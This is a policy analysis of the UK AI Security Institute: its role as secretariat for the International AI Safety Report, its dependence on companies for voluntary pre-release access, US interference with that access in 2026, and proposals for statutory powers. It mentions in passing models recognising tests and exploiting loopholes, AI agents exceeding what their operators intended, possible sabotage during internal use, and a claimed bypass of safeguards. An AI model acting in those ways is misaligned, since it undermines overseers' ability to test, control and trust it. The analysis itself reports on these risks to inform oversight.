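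We would expect that pattern if the secretariat had steered the report, but it has other possible causes. Bengio's reason is plausible, since governments were setting up the UN panel to cover human rights and the environment, among other things. Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had also left bias out of their lists, and many of the report's writers come from the same research community. Bengio has long been most worried about catastrophic risks, and the rules let him set the scope.

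The 2026 report's emphasis also differs from the institute's. It gives a full section to effects on jobs, a subject on which the institute had done little. One of its main findings was that testing models before release, the institute's speciality, had become harder to do reliably because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. That is awkward for the institute, but it has admitted the same about its own tests, so the finding is only modest evidence of the report's independence.

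### A security body as host

The case against the arrangement starts with the institute's other work. It works closely with British intelligence and defence agencies, and a former GCHQ official was directing it when the 2026 report came out. It also tests other countries' models, and Kyle had promised to share the results with Britain's allies. China's nominee on the advisory panel might reasonably hold back when commenting, because the institute collates the comments and also tested Kimi K3 with the American government.

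The secretariat has no vote on the content but can influence it. It helps choose the writers. It also collates comments from more than 30 nominees, and in doing so could make one objection look central and another minor. Under the 2024 principles, the process should be open "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues", which is an odd exception for a review of published science.

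Another problem is that the report can look like a UK government publication. The British Crown owned the copyright in 2026, and the report gave a DSIT email address for enquiries. Ali called the 2025 edition a "U.K. government report" in an article for a university whose researchers had contributed to it. In July 2026 the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and the secretariat presumably moved with it, which would bring the report's administrators closer to the prime minister.

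The official reply is that the staff provide support while the scientists decide what the report says. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the Chair's office, describes the secretariat's job as "operational support". The UK government wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the first full report. Because this assurance comes from the government whose influence is in question, it needs to be backed by the way the project is structured.

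The report is largely independent of the institute. It synthesises research and cites its sources, so readers can check whether a claim has support. The institute shares the secretariat's work with Mila, and the credits of the November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), already show this split between London and Quebec. Panel members who disagree can have their objections printed. China kept its place on the panel after the institute put "Security" in its name, which suggests that Beijing does not regard the report as an instrument of British intelligence.

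Bengio's final say as Chair is a weaker safeguard against the host's influence, because he has ties to the host. The AI Security Institute lists him as a member of its advisory board, and his nonprofit, LawZero, received one of its alignment grants. The 2026 credits give his posts at LawZero, Mila and the Université de Montréal, but not his seat on the institute's board. Including it would have been an easy way to provide the openness about contributors' interests that the principles call for.

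None of this suggests that Bengio takes instructions from the UK government. He was prominent before the institute existed, and his standing does not depend on it. He also tries to keep his roles separate. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, he spoke as a researcher rather than as Chair when he argued that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI. A more realistic worry is that the Chair, the writers and the secretariat already agree about which risks matter, so none of them would need to influence the others.

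### How the climate panel does it

The IPCC also relies on national hosts. Each of its three working groups has a technical support unit, which organises meetings, manages drafts and helps the authors. A government whose scientist co-chairs the group usually pays for the unit and houses it at a university or research centre. Britain's Met Office housed the unit for the group that assessed the impacts of climate change in the IPCC's 2007 report. The Met Office then belonged to the Ministry of Defence, so even a defence connection has a precedent. The comparison is limited, though, because weather forecasting is much less sensitive than testing cyberweapons.

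The IPCC also has protections that the AI report lacks. Several countries host its units, and its central secretariat is at the World Meteorological Organization in Geneva, so no single government runs the whole process. The IPCC also publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' responses. If the 2024 rules had required this for the AI report, outsiders could see who asked for changes, whether the writers agreed, and whether the panel supported the narrower scope of 2026.

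However, governments have more control over the IPCC's conclusions than over the report's, because they approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas Bengio can publish a finding that a government dislikes. Adopting the IPCC's model in full would therefore reduce the host's influence and increase every other government's.

The same choice arises with the UN panel, the most obvious candidate for a long-term home. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's first report came out on 1 July 2026 and covered seven areas, including human rights, culture, child safety and the environment. It therefore covers much of what the International AI Safety Report dropped. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how the findings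 informed a meeting of all 193 UN member states in Geneva that month.

Hosting the report at the UN would address the objection to a British security body hosting it, but might bring more political bargaining over the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that an advisory council should be able to revise the wording of the UN panel's reports by a two-thirds vote, to encourage political support. A single host would find it hard to steer such a process, but a large enough group of governments could weaken any finding it disliked.

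## Testing by invitation: access to models without legal power

The International AI Safety Report can draw on published research, but the institute's testers often need access to unreleased models, which exist only on their developers' computers. British law gives the testers no right to that access, so every test before release depends on the developer's consent.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in principle to give access to their models in 2023, first with the taskforce and then at the Bletchley summit. Both commitments were voluntary.

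Once a model is on sale, the institute can test it much as any customer could. Kimi K3 was already on sale when the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined it. But only a developer can provide a model before launch or show testers the parts that customers never see.

### What companies let the institute see

In September 2025, Anthropic described its cooperation with government testers. According to eWeek, the testers received systems at several stages of development, versions unavailable to the public, and internal security information. They also worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

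Deep access helps testers find out why a model seems safe. Suppose the public version gives useful help with 5 of 100 dangerous requests. If the model helps with 80 once the developer switches off its safeguards, the safeguards provide almost all the protection, and anyone who gets past them can get far more dangerous help. If it helps with only 6, the model has little dangerous knowledge. A tester with only the public version can't easily tell these cases apart.

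Companies have used the results. Anthropic said the testers' findings led it to change its defences. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. They cite the annual report of DSIT, the institute's former department, which had an interest in presenting the institute as a success. Anthropic, however, had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses in its own product.

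However, nobody has settled how much access is enough. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that evaluators have no shared definition of "sufficient" access, and that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Companies set the terms case by case. The institute might therefore receive one model six weeks before launch with its safeguards off and another two days before launch with them on, and could truthfully say it had tested both before release.

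The launch date also limits how long the tests can last. Automated tests take a week or two and expert work can take several more weeks, but the developer decides whether to wait for them to finish.

The institute chooses which of its findings to publish, and has long published only some. Companies can publish their own accounts. Readers could compare the institute's investigation of the July 2026 incident with Anthropic's, but they can't make that kind of comparison when the institute reports a weakness to a company in private.

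### Other agreements with the same companies

The British government also wants these companies to invest in the country and supply its public services, and it has made separate agreements with several of them for those purposes. Some of the companies help fund the institute's Alignment Project.

| Company | Testing and safety research | Other ties to the government or the institute |
|---|---|---|
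| Anthropic | Early and non-public versions of its models | Agreement on AI in public services, February 2025; support for the Alignment Project |
| OpenAI | Tests before release, including o1 and GPT-6 Astra | Memorandum on infrastructure and public services, July 2025; £5.6 million for the Alignment Project |
| Google DeepMind | Research partnership on monitoring models' reasoning and on AI's social effects, December 2025 | Agreement on science and public services, December 2025 |
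| Microsoft | Testing agreement with CAISI, May 2026 | Support for the Alignment Project, February 2026 |

CAISI has its own agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had made new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated the terms of its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Critics such as Heidy Khlaaf see a conflict of interest. A minister who has announced that a company will help run public services would be embarrassed if the institute then found the company's model unsafe. OpenAI's memorandum covered public services and also promised to share more technical information with the institute. Because the institute needs an invitation to test the next model, its staff have a reason to avoid harsh criticism of the current one.

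The institute's published findings give this worry limited support. Its August 2026 report on the July incident named Anthropic and OpenAI and described their models' behaviour in embarrassing detail. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, however, left out companies' names, which was convenient for a body that depends on their goodwill, even if the institute had a reasonable explanation. Outsiders can't settle the matter because they wouldn't see any criticism the institute had left out.

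### Washington asks to go first

In 2026 a company's consent stopped being enough to give testers access to its models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to show their most capable models to the US government before any other outside partner. The scheme is voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models it covers, so outsiders can't check whether a particular model qualifies.

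The US government can have exclusive access to a model for up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14.

This could leave the institute little time. If a developer finishes a model six weeks before launch and the Americans use all 30 days, the institute has 12 days left. That is enough for its automated tests but not for the expert work that might follow. If the developer finishes the model four weeks before launch, the institute gets it after its public release.

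Ten days after the order, the American government also used compulsion. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed it had bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone. On their face, the controls would also have covered the institute's British staff.

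The Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). But by mid-July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting models before their release.

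### The missing model

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved American organisations without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times first reported this, and Jones (2026) wrote in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible", but did not explain why the institute had to wait.

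OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, which the institute had tested before launch. The Cabinet Office mentioned that test when journalists asked about Anthropic, and added only that the institute continued to work closely with the company. British officials privately feared that American developers were turning protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

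Pressure from Washington is the most likely reason for Anthropic's decision, since the company tied wider access to its talks with the US government. But that pressure does not fully explain the decision. As eWeek noted, the institute had been able to test Mythos 5 in July even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations after a government review.

The July incident may have contributed, since Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations afterwards. But the institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations during its own pause, and could presumably have done the same with Mythos 5.1.

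Anthropic may also have resented the institute's report on the incident, which had come out four weeks before the launch. The only evidence for this is the timing, and the company went on to publish its own investigation alongside the institute's in October.

### The request and its reversal

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to the institute until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request reportedly covered the models launched that week. Neither company confirmed this.

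The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the administration's official reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners. A senior official added that the administration made the request "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

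The official's claim about a standing policy is hard to check. The institute's test of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict it, but American agencies might have finished with that model first.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. Developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with Washington, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026) relates in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the Telegraph credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and said the change also covered Google DeepMind. The White House gave no public reason, so the only available explanation is the Telegraph's, which reflects well on the British minister.

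Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. Nobody has published the dates on which the restriction began and ended. The gap was longer for Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5.1, which American organisations had been using for 40 days when the Telegraph reported the reversal.

The institute's access in 2026 varied from model to model.

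| Model | The institute's access |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested before launch; results published in April |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Tested in July with cyber safeguards off, despite limits on who could use it |
| Kimi K3 | Tested in July with CAISI, when the model was already on sale |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Withheld before its launch on 1 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before its launch on 3 September |
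| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Launched on 22 September; reportedly covered by the White House request |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested with cyber safeguards off; results published in December |

The last result shows that OpenAI was again giving the institute more access than an ordinary customer gets, but it does not show when that access began.

### How much the interruption matters

The American case has some merit. A model that can break into computer networks may find weaknesses in American government systems, and any government would want to fix them before more people had the model. A delay of a few weeks also matters less to the institute if the company delays its launch by the same amount.

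But if the launch goes ahead, Britain will miss the period when a company can most easily fix the problems the institute finds. CAISI is still expected to evaluate models, but Gizmodo reports doubts about whether it will remain free to share its findings. If only American agencies test a model before release and they publish nothing, the public will have no government account of its dangers when people start using it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and argued that the British institute had more capacity than CAISI.

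Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expected this to continue. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and so may see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He thought it "unserious" for Britain to base its AI strategy on the institute for more than another two years. The reversal a month later counts against the strongest form of this prediction, but the policy could change again, as it had in June.

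Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, blamed the voluntary system. He wrote that an institute that has to wait for companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that testing should be compulsory.

Europe's experience suggests the voluntary system has had advantages. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them, but RUSI notes that companies are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and did not have Mythos 5.1 either. The institute had tested Mythos 5 in July. Companies may have been more open with the institute because it could not punish them for what it found.

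That openness matters less when another government can overrule it. RUSI argues that companies have commercial reasons to please Washington, because early cooperation may help them win government contracts, and that each company is in a weak position when it negotiates alone. It thinks a shared industry standard for access would help them resist political pressure. Anthropic was particularly exposed to it, since the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk. An American company in that position could value the institute's work highly and still decide that sharing a model was too risky.

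## Researcher, standard-setter or regulator: what the institute should become

The White House's request in September 2026 showed how easily the institute could lose its early access to models. MPs, peers and campaigners were already asking whether a body without legal powers could still do its job. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Some want it to remain a research body, others want it to set standards for a private testing industry, and others want Parliament to create a right to inspect AI developers.

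### The AI bill that has not arrived

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for legislation, the new government repeated the aim but did not name a bill. According to the campaign group ControlAI, the government also promised, in its response to the January 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan, to make the institute a statutory body. An Act of Parliament would then define the institute's job, and ministers could no longer change it by themselves.

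Neither promise has produced a law. Ministers spent the next year and a half describing the institute as a research organisation, until a series of incidents in summer 2026 put them under pressure. After one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a committee asked in a letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

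On 7 September, Narayan (2026) told MPs in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, about cases in which AI agents, including the institute's own, had gone beyond what their operators intended. A month later he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

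Ministers then turned to an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would explore using the bill and the rules around it to deal with loss of control, and would look at how to identify and report near misses.

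On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry are to follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) wrote, more alarmingly, that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that did not comply. She added that Parliament would have only one real chance to scrutinise it.

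The two accounts are compatible, because a government can take a broad power for a modest purpose and settle the limits later. Smith also explained that the bill could apply to an AI developer if an energy company relied on its model, since the developer could then count as a critical supplier. This route works better for models already in use than for unreleased ones, which no energy company has yet bought, so it may not give the institute what it lacked in September.

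The bill was still not law at the end of November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, concluded that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

### The case for having no powers

The best argument for not changing the institute is that companies will share more with researchers who cannot fine them or delay a launch. A developer that finds a worrying weakness a month before launch can now discuss it freely with the institute, but would want its lawyers involved if the institute had either power. The institute got Mythos 5 sooner than the EU's cybersecurity agency did, which fits this argument but is only one case.

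A research body can also admit what it doesn't know. The institute says its tests cannot certify a model as safe. A licensing authority has to approve or reject each application, and the public would probably take a licence as a promise of safety. The authority would also need methods that could survive a legal challenge, which might make it slow to adopt new ones.

The July incident is another reason to separate research from enforcement, because an institute responsible for investigating such incidents would have had to investigate itself.

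However, the institute has always been more than a neutral observer. Its website lists influencing how companies develop AI and shaping global policymaking among its aims. It has no power to enforce these aims, so it relies on persuasion. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last of these may be the most serious, because the company decides what to do even when the institute considers its model dangerous.

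### An anchor for private testing firms

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on access to unreleased models. It would continue its research and also support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check other organisations' AI systems.

Their proposal builds on Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which they say several other national institutes already use. With sustained government support, Inspect could become the standard tool for the industry. New firms would not have to build their own, and British firms could hire people who already knew how to use it. The institute would then help decide what testers must be able to do in sensitive settings such as critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing and certification bodies, could certify firms that met those requirements.

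An electricity network operator that wanted to use an AI agent could then choose a tester from a list of certified firms. The institute would have helped set the requirements but would not test the agent itself. This could spread the institute's expertise much further than its 100 or so technical staff could alone. The US government could not easily interrupt the testing, because the firms would mostly test systems that British organisations were already buying.

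Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to work with ARIA on one or more large research problems. One candidate is AI verification, or checking claims about how a developer built and tested a system. Another is infrastructure for identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. They think Britain could be an honest broker on these technical subjects because the institute does not belong to either AI superpower.

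They acknowledge that the assurance role would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit, and warn against overstretching its staff. They also advise it not to become a research funder, although it was already funding research through the Alignment Project.

The commercial case is less certain than the technical one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite government figures showing that AI assurance adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy and could be worth nearly £20 billion with the right interventions. That would be close to twentyfold growth in an industry whose methods are still unsettled. An assurance firm that depends on repeat business also has a reason to be lenient with its clients, and certifying the firm's competence does not remove that incentive.

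Private firms could not take over all of the institute's work, because the government is unlikely to give them the secret information that some weapons-related tests require.

### The case for a legal right of access

In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws.

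His example also supports the people who want him to go further, because the inspectors of 1833 had a legal right to enter mills, while the institute has the experts but needs companies' permission to examine their models.

"Statutory powers" can mean several things, and the arguments for each differ. A right of access would let officials test a model but leave the company to decide whether to release it. A power to stop a release would give that decision to the state. A licensing system would go further, because nobody could develop certain models without permission.

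The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten separate gaps, including the lack of powers over access, the lack of powers to halt deployment, the absence of mandatory incident reporting and weak protection for whistleblowers. The committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, with researchers informing the decision. This doesn't require the institute to become the regulator, and the committee also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that made the institute's work possible.

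ControlAI wants a statutory regulator to license companies whose models exceed certain thresholds of computing power and general ability. The regulator would also ban some abilities, including autonomous self-improvement. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, a draft law on artificial superintelligence, treats automated AI research as something that speeds up the arrival of superintelligence. The draft's definition covers AI systems that, with material autonomy, do a substantial part of the work of designing, training or testing other AI systems. Enforcing rules on such work would require inspectors with access inside the company, because outsiders could not tell how a model was made by testing the finished version.

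Jurisdiction is the main practical difficulty. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee accepts that they are beyond Britain's legal reach. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then sell it elsewhere instead. British law also could not force an American company to break American export controls.

Smith argues that Britain must not lose access to models, because it has no developer of general-purpose AI of its own. She cites research by the think tank GovAI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These figures are weaker evidence against a frontier AI law than they look, because Britain had no such law, so something else must explain its 7%. The EU's general-purpose AI rules might explain some of the four-point gap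 between it and Britain, but so might its laws on data and online services.

Another body could hold the power to demand access and then ask the institute to do the testing. That would keep researchers out of enforcement, though companies would still know that what they told the institute might lead to an order against them.

### The October paper on best practice

The AI Security Institute chose a cautious version of the standard-setting role. On 22 September Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI systems. The institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on 12 October, the afternoon of Narayan's speech. He had introduced it as an initial view of areas where the government wanted progress.

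The institute wrote that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage its risks, and that risks were now emerging "during AI development itself". This weakens the assumption behind pre-deployment testing, which is that a model becomes dangerous mainly when the public gets it. A company may use a new model to write code or do research for months before selling it. If the model sabotages an experiment or weakens a security system during that time, a test in the fortnight before launch comes too late.

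The paper sets out the technical practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent for dealing with these risks. Daws (2026) described it in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three weeks earlier, describes in detail how outsiders could check such work. It proposes giving independent assessors roughly the access an employee has to a developer's staff, documents and internal systems. They would first examine how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. GovAI wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. The heads of leading AI companies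 had recently committed to hosting such assessors.

The institute added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It wanted to contribute to an industry-wide effort, and thought the resulting best practice could later inform formal technical standards. That is realistic for a body without powers, and rules are likely to be better if they are based on practices engineers have already tried than if officials devise them from scratch.

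But the government had taken a similar approach in October 2023, when it published a list of safety processes for frontier AI companies and six companies released their own safety policies. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* explained that the list was not mandatory policy. Three years later the government was again asking for voluntary good practice, this time for more dangerous systems. Narayan told developers that day, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", which leaves developers to judge whether their controls are adequate.

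### The letter to the prime minister

De Zoete and Burnikell addressed their four-page letter to Burnham on 29 November, and he asked the institute to publish it the next day. They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems.

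The danger they describe is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop each new model. If AI tools cut that to nine months for every model after the first, ten models take 93 months instead of 120. If each model instead cuts the time for the next by a quarter, the ten take about 45 months. A real company would face other limits, such as a shortage of computing power, but people would still have less and less time to test each model before its successor arrived.

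Evidence that AI is speeding up development does not by itself show which of these patterns is under way. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026) says Burnham cited a finding by the institute that self-improvement itself had accelerated sharply in recent months. This claim is stronger, but the article only summarises a Reuters report.

The institute's alignment team had already made a similar point about safety methods in May 2025. This time the directors gave the warning to the prime minister as advice, and he acted on it in public. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reported that the prime minister told the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair Commons committees, that AI might soon improve itself "without human direction".

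### The government's response

The Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Burnham wanted countries to agree on four guardrails. For each one, the table shows what the institute can do now and what a law could add, based on the gaps the Commons committee identified.

| Guardrail | What the institute can do now | What a law could add |
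|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Research alignment and control, and test models that companies share | Rules on using models inside companies, and a power to halt deployment |
| Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | Ask companies for information and publish its own findings | Mandatory reporting and protection for whistleblowers |
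| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Carry out checks by invitation | A right of access |
| AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Test safeguards and advise on weaknesses | Safety evidence before release, and compensation for people who suffer harm |

Burnham promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He asked the companies for transparency and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, so his third guardrail still depended on their consent.

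An international agreement could solve part of the jurisdiction problem, since companies would find it harder to avoid rules that all the large economies shared. But it would need the support of the United States, which had withdrawn its backing from the International AI Safety Report less than a year earlier.

The Budget's £500 million, which the institute had to share with cyber defence and public services, came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. A tenth of the £500 million would give the institute £50 million, or about nine months of its mid-2026 funding. Cyber defence had a strong claim on the rest because a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools.

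### Loss of control under the name "Security"

The letter makes the fear that the Center for AI Policy voiced in February 2025 look even less justified, because AI systems that fail without anyone misusing them were now central to the institute's advice to the prime minister. The letter also fits Kyle's earlier, broad use of the word "security".

The evidence for Transformer's reading is mixed. If the new name was political cover for work on catastrophic risk, ministers no longer needed it by November 2026, since Burnham was speaking openly about losing control of AI. But the October plan fits that reading, because ministers had failed to produce an AI safety bill and planned to deal with loss of control through a cyber security bill instead.

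The vocabulary had also changed again. Rachovitsa argued in 2025 that the British and American governments were erasing the language of AI safety. A year later Burnham's office wrote in a letter that he would put "AI safety" at the top of the G20 agenda, while the institute doing the work still had "Security" in its name. This suggests that the choice of words depended more on the politics of the moment than on a settled view of the institute's purpose. Two prime ministers and a summer of incidents separate the renaming from the letter, so the letter is weak evidence of what Kyle intended.

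The response doesn't address the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint. Burnham's fourth guardrail is about AI as a force for good, but the announcement doesn't mention bias or discrimination.

### What evidence would favour each role

The institute could help settle the argument about access by publishing a log. For each leading model, the log would record how many days the testers had before launch, whether the developer had switched off the safeguards, and whether it fixed the problems they found. If nearly every developer gave several weeks of deep access through 2027, including when the US government objected, the case for legal powers would be much weaker. Repeated refusals, or a release despite a serious warning, would strengthen it.

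For the assurance role, the best test would be to give the same AI system to several private firms without telling them one another's results. If they used Inspect and reached similar conclusions, which the institute could reproduce, a certificate would be meaningful. Certification would be premature if one firm found a serious weakness and four others missed it. AISI's July 2026 announcement of the international network's first guidance shows that governments can agree on methods without legal force, but it doesn't show that testers using those methods get the same results.

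Europe offers the most useful evidence on legally compelling companies to cooperate. If the EU's AI Office uses its legal powers to see models earlier and in more depth than the institute does, fear of a regulator will look like a temporary obstacle. If companies give the Office only what the law requires, or keep more of their models out of Europe, Britain would have reason to limit any new law to access and incident reporting.
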